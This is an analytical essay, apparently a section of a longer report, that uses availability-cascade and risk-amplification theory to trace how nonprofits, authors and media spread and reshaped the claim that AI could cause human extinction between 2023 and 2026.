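# Who spread the claim that AI could cause human extinction, and how the media changed it

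## What are availability entrepreneurs and amplification stations?

An availability entrepreneur is a person or group that deliberately makes a danger easy to call to mind in order to advance an agenda. An amplification station is a person or institution that receives a message about risk, strengthens or weakens it, and passes it on. Both terms come from research on how societies respond to hazards such as toxic waste and nuclear power, and are decades older than the current public argument about AI. They also apply to the spread of the claim that advanced AI could kill all humans (the extinction claim). Since 2023, people and institutions have carried this claim from specialist forums to front pages and legislatures. Who spread it and how they changed it are separate questions from whether it is true.

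### Judging a danger by what comes to mind

The term "availability entrepreneurs" draws on the psychology of how people judge likelihood. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often estimate how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they named the availability heuristic. For example, a driver who passes an overturned car feels for a while that an accident is more likely, although the road is no more dangerous than before.

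The shortcut usually works, because common events are easier to remember than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. In one of their studies, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people thought first place was more common for most of them, because words that begin with K are much easier to think of than words with K as the third letter.

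Human extinction has no past cases from which to estimate its odds. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems to have no relevant past, people try to construct a story that leads to it from the present, and judge its likelihood by how easily a story comes to mind or how compelling it is. If they can think of no reasonable story, they call the event impossible or nearly so. After watching a film in which a malfunction starts a nuclear war, they may think such a war more likely than before. This idea was speculation, without an experiment behind it, but it matters here because it suggests people can either overestimate or underestimate a risk. Tversky and Kahneman cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living with flood risk had trouble imagining a flood unlike those they had already seen.

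### How a cascade builds

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999), an article by an economist and a legal scholar, tries to explain why millions of people come to fear the same thing in the same year. A mental shortcut in one person's head does not explain this. The article attributes it to an availability cascade, a self-reinforcing process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. People keep the process going because they want to learn the truth from one another and because they want one another's approval.

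The learning part can start when Ames gives the impression that he believes a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has serious doubts but comes to agree because Ames seems convinced. Cotton would have dismissed the idea as silly, but he begins to take it seriously because two people now believe it. Douglas sees three alarmed people and accepts the claim without further thought. By the time Entin hears of it, all his friends agree, and he reasons that they cannot all be wrong. Nobody in the chain has behaved foolishly, since each lacked good information and used what the others appeared to know. Kuran and Sunstein say such a chain requires that most people have little reliable information of their own and that they differ in how easily they are persuaded, since otherwise they would all change their minds at once. A belief that spreads this way can be nearly universal and still rest on very little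 evidence, so people may suddenly abandon it.

The wish for approval can change what people say without changing what they think. Suppose two neighbors declare the dump dangerous. A third is unconvinced but agrees aloud so that they won't think him stupid or callous. A fourth hears three alarmed voices, doesn't know that one is feigned, and comes to believe the dump is dangerous. Kuran and Sunstein regard cascades driven only by learning from others as exceptional, and think that learning and the wish for approval ordinarily reinforce each other. As doubters fall silent, the case against the claim gets harder to find, which they call an unavailability cascade. One open dissenter can make a large difference. They cite Solomon Asch's experiment on judging the length of lines, in which a third of the subjects gave a plainly wrong answer when everyone else in the room had been told to give it.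 The rate fell below one percent when a single confederate disagreed with the others.

A cascade can also lead most of a society to dismiss a grave risk, through the same two motives, if people hear reassurance and gain approval for staying calm. Some cascades stay within a small group, such as a circle of activists, without anyone outside noticing.

Kuran and Sunstein built the theory from existing research on herd behavior and psychology and illustrated it with a handful of American scares, which they say they chose because the cases fit well. The article makes a good case that cascades happen, but it doesn't measure how often they do or how much of any particular scare they account for.

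### People who start cascades on purpose

Availability entrepreneurs are people who understand how a cascade works and try to start one. According to Kuran and Sunstein, they fix people's attention on a specific problem, interpret events in a particular way, and try to make certain information more salient. Together, these planned activities make up an availability campaign.

Their main example is Lois Gibbs, who lived at Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old waterway that a chemical company had filled with more than 21,000 tons of waste. In June 1978 Gibbs read frightening stories in the local newspaper. She went from door to door with a petition and became president of the homeowners' association. Her campaign included all three acts. She and her associates decided to take a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol, which she later described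 as a way of staying in the news. When the state health commissioner proposed to move pregnant women and children under two, she interpreted the precaution as an admission that everyone was in danger, and told him that leaving the rest behind would be murder. She also urged residents to report every change in their health to doctors and officials, down to a few extra pimples, so that the record of possible harm would grow. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law on abandoned waste sites, which called for $1.6 billion of spending over five years.

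Kuran and Sunstein think the danger at Love Canal remains unproven, citing later health and soil studies that found nothing abnormal. But by their definition, someone who campaigned in the same way against a hazard that turned out to be deadly would also be an availability entrepreneur.

The definition doesn't require bad faith either. A footnote allows any combination of selfish and altruistic motives, although the article's abstract sounds more accusatory, describing availability entrepreneurs as activists who "manipulate the content of public discourse". Many of them, "perhaps most" in the article's words, believe more or less what they say, because they use the availability heuristic like everybody else. An anti-nuclear activist whose friends are all anti-nuclear activists, for example, hears about the danger every day.

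Kuran and Sunstein think that campaigns can also do good. One of their cases is the news stories about suicide that appear every Christmas. Hotlines supply these stories at the time of year when tax deductions make donors generous, although the suicide rate is not unusually high then. The stories mislead and may even prompt imitation, but the people who run the hotlines want to prevent deaths, and the donations may well prevent more deaths than the publicity causes. Another case is second-hand smoke. A person who complained about it alone looked prissy, and it took an organized effort to change that. Kuran and Sunstein also imagine a case in which global warming is a serious problem but people who say so are treated as fanatics. Those who agree would keep quiet, and a campaign might be the only way to get them to speak up.

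Availability entrepreneurs can work anywhere, including in government, the media, business and the home, and they often work against each other. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, environmental groups used the disaster to press for stricter safeguards, while oil and shipping companies reminded the public of earlier false alarms and advertised themselves as green. Kuran and Sunstein describe this as a market in which risks compete for attention. Which risks get attention depends on timing and on what an audience is already prepared to believe, so a side with less money and fewer votes may still win if it times its campaign well and puts pressure on the right groups. People who want a danger to look small are availability entrepreneurs too. A company that publicizes every failed prediction of disaster makes those failures easier to recall, just as its opponents do with actual disasters.

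### What a station does to a message

Eleven years before the article on cascades, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), a group of geographers, psychologists and other risk researchers, asked why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes cause enormous public concern. Their paper, *The Social Amplification of Risk*, uses a model from communications theory. A source sends a signal, and a series of transmitters each decode it and send out a new one until it reaches a final receiver. Each transmitter can change the message twice, when understanding it and when putting it into new words.

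They list seven kinds of station: the scientist who carries out and communicates the technical assessment, the institution that manages the risk, the news media, activist organizations, opinion leaders within social groups, personal networks, and public agencies. Individuals are stations too, since everyone who hears a warning changes it in some way before repeating it. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) updates the list, adding social media platforms alongside the press and broadcasters and giving influencers as an example of opinion leaders.

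Inside a station, the 1988 paper supposes, the work goes through seven steps:

1. Filter the incoming signals, because nobody can attend to them all.
2. Decode the ones that remain.
3. Draw inferences from them, often with mental shortcuts.
4. Attach social values to the information, to decide what ought to follow for policy.
5. Talk it over with one's own group, to interpret it and see whether it holds up.
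6. Form an intention to tolerate the risk or to act against it, or against whoever manages it.
7. Act, alone or with others, to accept, ignore, tolerate or change the risk.

The availability heuristic enters at the third step, and the social pressures that interested Kuran and Sunstein enter at the fifth.

Four attributes of information make amplification more likely: volume, dispute, dramatization and symbolic connotations. A large volume of stories about one hazard draws attention to it and away from others, whether or not the stories are accurate. When experts dispute each other's claims in public, listeners may conclude that nobody understands the hazard, so a rebuttal can leave an already frightened audience more worried. As an example of dramatization, Kasperson and colleagues recall a report during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that a hydrogen bubble could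 blow the head off the reactor within two days. Symbolic connotations are the associations that a word or picture carries, such as the mushroom cloud that nuclear energy calls up. The researchers suspected that adding or deleting symbols may be the most powerful single way to change a message. Events can also matter for their signal value, meaning what people take an event to reveal about a danger, apart from the harm it does.

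An amplification station can also weaken a message, which is called attenuation. The 1988 examples were indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, serious hazards that attracted little public interest. Some attenuation is necessary, since no one could cope with the full force of every known hazard. A station can also amplify and attenuate the same danger. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing a fumigant, ethylene dibromide, while the public was intensely worried about food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on those two routes, although it knew that fumes from leaded gasoline were another significant source of exposure. Because the agency's scientists had already filtered the information, politicians and reporters heard from the start about cancer risks from contaminated food and water, but not from the air.

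The scheme is easier to apply than to test. In their 2022 update, Kasperson and colleagues call it a conceptual framework, not a theory, and report that some critics say it cannot be tested and is useful at most for describing a scare after the event. A more philosophical dispute is whether there is a "true" risk for the stations to distort. Kasperson and colleagues also note that researchers have written mostly about amplification, although attenuation is thought to be as common. In *Social amplification, social representations and identity processes*, Breakwell (2014) uses two theories from social psychology to help explain why messages change.

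Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) tested one part of the framework experimentally in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*. They arranged people in 15 chains of up to ten. The first person in each chain read press articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and discussed it with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The researchers recorded every conversation and tracked 61 items of information. In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 items, 13 of them reached the next conversation, and 3 reached the end, each in distorted form. The messages in different chains also became less alike. On average, 53 percent of the items in one chain's message were missing from another's at the first position, and 87 percent were missing at the tenth.

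Negative statements were dropped more slowly than positive ones, so they made up a growing share of the message as it got shorter. To see who was responsible, Moussaïd and colleagues divided the number of negative statements each person passed on by the number that person had received, and did the same for positive statements. Most people passed on a larger share of the negative statements than of the positive ones. A minority did the reverse and made triclosan sound safer than they had heard it was. People who thought the chemical was dangerous tended to play up the danger, though the correlation was weak (0.25).

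The listeners moved too. In the model that the researchers fitted to their results, a person's new estimate of the risk is

new estimate = old estimate + 0.45 × (share of negative statements heard − old estimate),

with everything on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who starts at 0.40 and hears a message that is 80 percent negative ends up at 0.58. That person then passes on a message colored by the new estimate. In simulations, even a perfectly balanced message tended to become one-sided after enough retellings, usually in the direction of whatever the group had believed at the outset. The experiment concerns one chemical and private conversation, and newspapers and television have habits that people in a laboratory do not. But it does show that a warning can gain in alarm while it loses its content, with no one in the chain intending either.

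### One warning, four hands

People are availability entrepreneurs because of their aims, whereas an amplification station is defined by its place in the chain that spreads a claim, whatever its aims. One actor can be both.

A computer scientist gives a lecture on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. She estimates a 10 percent chance of human extinction if companies build it before anyone knows how to control it, and a 20 percent chance that they will do so within twenty years. She says both figures are guesses. Multiplied together, they give a 2 percent chance of extinction by this route.

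Her university's press officer reads the lecture and uses one sentence of it for a press release. He headlines the release "Scientist puts extinction risk from AI at 10 percent" and puts the condition on that estimate in the fourth paragraph. He holds the release for a week, until the legislature has a hearing on AI and reporters need related material for their stories.

A newspaper editor with room for nine words writes that AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone. The headline leaves out the scientist's "if", and its figure is five times what the scientist's own numbers imply. The editor also adds a picture of a metal skull, a symbol that wasn't in the lecture. Other papers then copy the story, which increases the volume of coverage.

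That evening a talk show invites two guests. A critic calls the figure nonsense, which gives the show a dispute. A campaigner who wants a ban on superintelligence repeats "one in ten" four times and asks whether viewers would drive their children across a bridge with those odds. The host ends with a joke about being murdered by a toaster. Some viewers go to bed frightened, while others remember the joke and take the warning less seriously than they would have if they had heard the lecture.

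Everyone here is an amplification station, including the scientist. The campaigner is also an availability entrepreneur, with an agenda, a comparison chosen for its vividness and a figure to promote. The editor, who wanted readers and had no plans for AI policy, is only a station. The press officer is harder to classify. He deliberately chose his moment for maximum attention, but he wanted publicity for the university. Kuran and Sunstein would accept a selfish motive, but they would also want to see an attempt to start a cascade, and a day's coverage is hardly a cascade. Nothing in the lecture suggests that the scientist was trying to do more than answer the question, though evidence that she had first tried several figures on test audiences would change that assessment.

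### Three questions to ask of each actor

An availability entrepreneur may want a law, a sale, a donation, a reputation or the survival of humanity, and often wants more than one of these. Proof that someone gained from a warning therefore does not show that they disbelieved it.

One sign of an availability entrepreneur is that they chose a message or its timing to make the claim more salient. Evidence of this includes a release held back to coincide with a hearing, a slogan that beat others in testing, or a qualification that was in the draft but is missing from the final text. Speaking plainly at an ordinary moment counts against the label, even when the message is alarming.

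Kuran and Sunstein credit availability entrepreneurs with at least a working knowledge of the availability heuristic, though it need not be academic. A published media strategy, an internal memo, or an interview in which the actor explains the choice of words would show that the actor understood how attention works. The size of the audience would not show this, because small accidents can set off a cascade, and a person may reach a hundred million people without having planned it.

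## How did campaign groups put human extinction on front pages?

Three American nonprofits did much to spread the extinction claim beyond specialist forums. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement about extinction, signed by the heads of three leading AI companies, among others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute relied on writing published under the name of its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, first a magazine article and then a book. The groups shared a worry and some of the same people, but they disagreed about how to express it, and the form each chose changed what the public heard.

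### A letter with a demand

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. It had collected signatures for open letters about AI since 2015, but none drew as much attention as the one it released at the end of March 2023. OpenAI had launched GPT-4, then the most capable model available to the public, two weeks earlier.

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop quickly. During the pause, the companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks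 on AI-generated material and legal liability for harm.

The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. Its core argument is a series of four questions. The first two are about propaganda and lost jobs, which any newspaper reader would recognize as concerns. The third is whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the fourth is whether to risk losing control of civilization. Readers who already believed that AI could cause human extinction could find that claim in the third question, but people could also sign because of the first two without believing it.

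According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI*, published on March 31, 2023, institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with the eminent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signers did not help draft the letter and learned of it only when the institute approached them.

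Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signers on March 29, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and by May 5 the count had reached 27,565. Some early names were false. Someone had shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended and before the Future of Life Institute was ready to check signatures, and pranksters added people who had not signed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had to announce that he had never signed and disagreed with the premise. The institute said it had improved its process and that all the names at the top of the list were genuine, but it did not give the same assurance for all 27,565. Some of the real signers also had reservations, and the institute replied that it did not expect full agreement.

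The letter's first footnote cites twelve works to support the statement that extensive research shows profound risks from AI with "human-competitive intelligence". One is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which argued that language models string words together without understanding them, and that people come to harm when they mistake the result for thought. The letter cited this paper in support of a warning about "ever more powerful digital minds". The paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, responded in a joint statement within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking, but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They were worried about harms that were already happening: the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration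 of power in a few hands.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who co-wrote another of the twelve works, also objected to how the letter used her research. She told Reuters that AI did not need to reach human-level intelligence to worsen existing dangers such as nuclear war.

The institute answered the charge of hype by saying that many leading scientists thought AI as capable as humans was achievable, and that companies were openly trying to build it. It acknowledged the possibility that "we, and many others, are wrong about this". It also said that people could be concerned about both present and later harms.

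No leading lab announced a pause, but the institute had always had a second purpose. It said the letter could "help channel the political will" for measures that would take much longer than six months, and it noted the intense media coverage with satisfaction. The demand was also imprecise, because nobody had a measure of "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute later suggested that the limit could be an amount of computation.

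### An article that needed no signatures

Yudkowsky had been writing about the dangers of superintelligence for two decades when *TIME* published his article, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down", on March 29, 2023. He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none, but he had not signed the letter calling for one because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. His colleague Nate Soares, then the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's executive director, signed it.

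Yudkowsky focused his article on extinction rather than propaganda. He thought the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would track sales of specialized chips and lower the permitted amount of computation as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a rogue data center, he thought the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. He also wrote about the grief of seeing a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking that she would not get a chance to grow up.

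Yudkowsky was writing an article alone, not a petition that a coalition had to agree on, so he could give his reasons, state his real demand and use an image from family life. But the article's length gave critics more to choose from. Many repeated what he said about air strikes and left out the treaty that the strikes were supposed to enforce. Yudkowsky spent some time afterwards explaining that he had not called for private violence or a nuclear first strike.

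Sympathetic readers could also get Yudkowsky's demand wrong. *MIRI Task 01042026* (Mazraei, 2026), a trial exercise for a communications job at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes his article as a call for a six-month shutdown. Yudkowsky had written it to say that six months was not enough. In less than three years, someone who wanted to work for the institute had confused the article with the letter it was replying to.

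### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety, a young San Francisco nonprofit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, took the opposite approach. Its *Statement on AI Risk*, released on May 30, 2023, declares in one 22-word sentence that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble is more than twice as long as the statement.

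David Krueger, a computer scientist then at Cambridge, later told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, that he had initiated the statement. He said researchers had for years treated extinction as taboo and feared that raising it would hurt their careers. The organizers first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. It then reached the major AI labs, where some employees signed it.

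Hendrycks explained that the omissions were deliberate in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), a *New York Times* report published on the day of the release. He wanted a short statement that could unite experts who shared a general concern but feared different things or wanted different remedies. Asking for 30 different measures at once, he said, "dilutes the message". Because the statement named no mechanism or policy, a scientist who feared engineered viruses could sign beside one who feared machines that escape human control, and the head of an AI company could sign beside someone who wanted that company closed. Supporters who discussed the statement online thought it was also shrewd to leave out climate change, since the comparison would have annoyed both sides in American politics.

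According to the preamble, people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement "aims to overcome this obstacle" and to create common knowledge of how many experts take these risks seriously. Common knowledge is something that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows. A researcher may suspect that half the department is worried and still keep quiet for fear that colleagues would laugh. A public list of names removes that fear. Kuran and Sunstein had imagined this remedy for people too timid to speak about global warming, and the center put it into practice for AI.

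More than 350 people had signed by the day of release. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included three winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest honor), the standard AI textbook's authors, and scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and the form on its *Statement on AI Risk* page required a work email address and an affiliation. This made it harder for members of the public to sign than it had been with the March letter, which kept the list short and gave each name more weight. Some celebrities also signed, including the musician Grimes. So did Dori-Hacohen, who had objected to the institute's use of her work in March.

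The signatures on this sentence are strong evidence that many informed people think the risk deserves attention, but they do not show how large the signatories think it is, how soon they expect it or how it would happen. A scientist who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign in good conscience, because with eight billion people alive, that chance works out at eight million expected deaths, slightly more than governments officially attributed to Covid-19. Someone who puts the chance at nine in ten could sign the same sentence.

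The center's own press release blurred this distinction on the first day with the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signers had agreed that governments should make both risks priorities, but the headline compared the risks themselves. Hendrycks also went further than the sentence when speaking for himself. He told Australia's ABC, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global*, that AI "poses serious risks of human extinction". He believed this, and many signers probably did too, but they had signed only a statement that the risk should be a priority.

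A week later, the Center for AI Safety used its newsletter to reassure people who cared more about bias, misinformation and weapons. It said these problems were urgent too, and backed proposals from AI ethics researchers to make developers liable for the harm their systems cause. Far fewer people probably read the newsletter than saw the headlines in the *New York Times* and on the BBC.

### From experts to the kitchen table

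The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement relied on the authority of experts. Two years later, the center tried to reach people who were unlikely to read a list of professors. In *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, it announced an effort to make AI risk "a kitchen-table conversation". Sherman, a prize-winning journalist, had started a podcast about extinction from AI in late 2023 after becoming alarmed by what he read about it. The podcast had gained more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months.

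The announcement is close to a written plan for an availability campaign. It promises "emotionally resonant video ads", deals with influencers, targeted print advertising, and new podcasts that would use humor and "parental instinct" to reach audiences beyond academia and policy. Sherman's contribution says extinction "is quite literally your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". The 2023 sentence referred to mitigating a risk, but Sherman describes a vivid scene and leaves out the uncertainty. Hendrycks, who had kept the earlier message to 22 words so that cautious people could sign it, welcomed Sherman in the same release.

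According to dirk, a contributor to a forum for people who work on such causes, the center later fired Sherman for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI labs if they understood the size of the risk. The account is second-hand, relayed from a post by another podcaster, Liron Shapira. The argument that followed shows how campaigners talk about their own messages. Some thought the center had given in to a pressure campaign over a remark that followed naturally from the stakes. One asked why it had hired Sherman at all if it was going to object to the podcast. Another guessed that the center wanted to stay respectable enough for large donors and for its work on legislation. A commenter on the other side argued that a public speaker has to consider the most unstable listener as well as the average one.

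The dispute shows a problem with the strategy. Messages this alarming lead people to ask what they should do, and the center offered little. In its announcement, it told people that if they could talk about AI risk at home, they were "already part of the solution". Someone who believed in a threat to slaughter their family might well look for a stronger response than talking.

The center then changed its tone. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety (2026) named Rochelle Nadhiri, who had run communications at the brokerage Robinhood, as head of public engagement. Her stated task is to turn research into "narratives that reach and move audiences", so the center was still interested in persuasion. But the announcement refers to real institutions and policy decisions and doesn't use the word "extinction".

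### The title of a book

By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which began in 2000 as a research group, shifted most of its effort to communications around 2024 because it had come to think that technical work would not solve the problem in time. Its communications strategy that year aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Mazraei quotes a passage from the strategy in which the institute rejects advice to soften its message. "Several people have told me we should be more diplomatic and less bold," it reads, but "we're not following their advice". The institute hoped to shatter the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme.

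Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025. Its title is a policy argument in six words, and it works as a slogan even for people who never open the book. In the book, they predict that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, but they leave open the possibility that people with far better knowledge could one day build it safely. They themselves left the condition about current techniques and understanding out of the title, as a newspaper might in a headline.

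Soares announced the book in May, four months before publication, and asked sympathizers to order early, because advance orders count toward first-week sales and could help it reach the bestseller lists. The institute sent the manuscript to readers outside its usual circle and publicized their praise in June. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, endorsed it, as did the actor Stephen Fry and several former national security officials. Such endorsements publicly linked well-known people to the book's warning, somewhat as signatures on a statement would, but Bernanke could call the book clear and compelling without agreeing that everyone would die. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller.

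In an online essay that June, "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger", Soares also urged colleagues to say plainly and often what they believed about the danger. He thought that speakers who seem embarrassed by a warning teach listeners to find it embarrassing. Some campaigners later complained that the movement had wasted the attention the title had drawn by responding with qualifications and alternative scenarios, which they wanted held back until after the initial shock.

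Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge an unprecedented event by how easily they can tell a story that leads to it, and this part of the campaign fits that idea well. A long section of the book follows an imaginary AI from its training to the end of humanity. But interviews often left the story out. Mazraei reports that a document on AI in the media, the *AI Zeitgeyser*, found many of Soares's explanations of the disaster "over-polished and too compressed" for general audiences. The document also repeatedly noted the lack of an AI equivalent of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film that showed Americans a nuclear war in Kansas. Mazraei similarly found that one television interview gave hardly any idea of what extinction would look like. Mazraei wrote the exercise as an applicant, and it does not speak for the institute. It also cites a message-testing study, *From Catastrophic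 to Concrete*, in which warnings about existential risk did worse than any other theme in every demographic group. Mazraei advised the institute to consider jobs, children and mental health, which did better.

The institute's refusal to soften its message makes it harder to describe as simply manipulative. If it had wanted only attention or influence, it could have talked about jobs. It kept talking about extinction, apparently because its leaders expect it to happen. It still chose the title, the endorsers and the sales plan carefully.

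### Thirty words, and then one company

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which was much shorter than its 2023 letter. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. At 30 words, it is eight words longer than the Center for AI Safety's sentence, and its preamble also mentions creating common knowledge. But it still made a demand, and a more drastic one than the six-month pause the institute sought in 2023, because the prohibition might never end. The preamble mentions extinction last, in a list that starts with economic obsolescence and includes loss of freedom and national security.

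The signers included many people from outside AI research. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and Meghan, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The institute opened the statement to everyone, and the total passed 100,000. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed an earlier sentence about priorities, but they did not sign this statement, which called for a prohibition that would have stopped their most ambitious work. Only people without such work could call for the prohibition, which made the royal and political names more valuable.

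The Center for AI Safety's next statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), accuses one company, Anthropic, of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It says Anthropic uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the center alleges that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage. The center also objects that the company dropped a promise to pause unilaterally and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

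The statement appeared on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, and its preamble gives the share offering as the occasion. None of the other texts has such an obvious reason for its date. Reporters were already writing about Anthropic that week. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter, reported that the offering raised more than $81 billion, a record.

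The Center for AI Safety was less clear about its own role. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it said it had "joined a rare coalition" by signing the statement. That wording makes the coalition look more spontaneous than if the center had said it assembled the group. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote that the center had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signers. The contact addresses on the statement's website also belong to the center.

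The coalition was strange. Its signers included Soares; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; and Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the intellectual circles that the extinction claim came from. Sherman signed as founder of a separate group, The AI Risk Network. Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei had been among the first names on the center's 2023 list, and now their company was the target. The 2026 text mentions power and loss of control but leaves out extinction, which many of the signers do not expect, to keep the coalition together. The center's newsletter brought extinction back in a headline about Anthropic's warnings of "Existential AI Threats".

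### What each form gained and lost

| Text | What it asked for | Who could lend a name | Place of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month halt to the largest training runs | Anyone, at first with weak checks | Implied by one question |
| *TIME* article, March 2023 | Indefinite worldwide shutdown | Its author alone | Stated as the likeliest outcome |
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | Priority, with no policy | People with a work email and affiliation, after checks | The whole subject |
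| Book, September 2025 | Worldwide halt to superintelligence | Two authors and invited endorsers | In the title |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibition with two conditions for lifting it | Anyone | Last item in the preamble |
| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | Rejection of one company's claim to safety | Anyone | Absent |

The one-sentence statement contained the fewest demands and attracted the most powerful signers. Specifying how AI could cause extinction would have lost the signers who feared a different mechanism, and calling for a ban would have lost the company heads. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, by contrast, contained nearly everything he wanted to say, and his was the only name on it.

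The 2023 extinction statement was a single sentence that gave no reasons, so its brevity also left other people to explain it. Hendrycks offered one reason, reporters and television guests offered others, and readers could not tell which of them the signers accepted. The pause letter lost less of its meaning because it set out reasons and a program of reform, though most people who heard about it probably remembered only the length of the proposed pause and Elon Musk's name.

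All three groups fit Kuran and Sunstein's description of availability entrepreneurs, though the evidence is weaker for the pause letter. Hendrycks's remark about dilution and the plan to use parental instinct both show a deliberate choice of words. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote down a communications strategy and organized early sales. The pause letter's embargo shows that its release was planned, and the Future of Life Institute wanted political momentum. But embargoes are ordinary practice, and GPT-4 gave the institute a reason to speak in March whatever else was in the news. None of this suggests that the campaigners disbelieved their warnings. Yudkowsky had been giving his for about twenty years, mostly to small audiences.

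### Exaggeration or a broken silence

Critics in 2023 thought the groups were exaggerating a speculative danger. Some of the skeptics in Roose's report considered AI too immature to pose an existential threat, and worried more about biased and incorrect answers. Their view of the technology is now outdated, since AI systems can do far more than GPT-4 could. Gebru and her colleagues objected that talk of all-powerful machines flatters the companies that build them and draws attention away from people who are already being hurt. More capable systems do not refute this objection, and may give the companies more to boast about. Some people who take extinction seriously had a narrower complaint about the 2025 book. The philosopher William MacAskill, for example, thought its arguments did not justify its near certainty.

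The groups replied that the real distortion had been experts' earlier silence about their fears. Hendrycks called the 2023 statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had been worried in private, and told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". Krueger's testimony about frightened researchers supports this account. Both men have an interest in it, but there is other evidence for it. The day after Yudkowsky's article appeared, a Fox News reporter read out its prediction at a White House briefing, and the press secretary laughed. The Center for AI Safety recalled the episode in its newsletter two months later. Hundreds of specialists then signed the center's statement quickly, which is what one would expect if many of them had been waiting for others to join them.

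The two accounts are compatible. A field can be too timid to mention a danger, and the people who finally mention it can still overstate how likely it is. The earlier silence doesn't show how large the danger is. The reply also becomes weaker as more people discuss the risk. It was a good reason to publish a single sentence without details in May 2023, when a scientist could still fear ridicule for using the word "extinction". By the time the claim was in the title of a bestseller, people found it easier to raise and needed the missing details more. Kuran and Sunstein would add that a list of famous names can in turn make doubters reluctant to speak, although LeCun and the *Stochastic Parrots* authors went on objecting loudly.

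## Why did Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google carry such weight?

On May 1, 2023, about five weeks after the pause letter and four weeks before the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and feared the technology he had helped to create. He was one man leaving a part-time job, with no organization or petition behind him, yet news outlets from Britain to the Philippines were carrying the story within about a day. His standing explains part of this attention, and the rest comes from people's tendency to treat a resignation as a disclosure.

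### A scientist who had been right before

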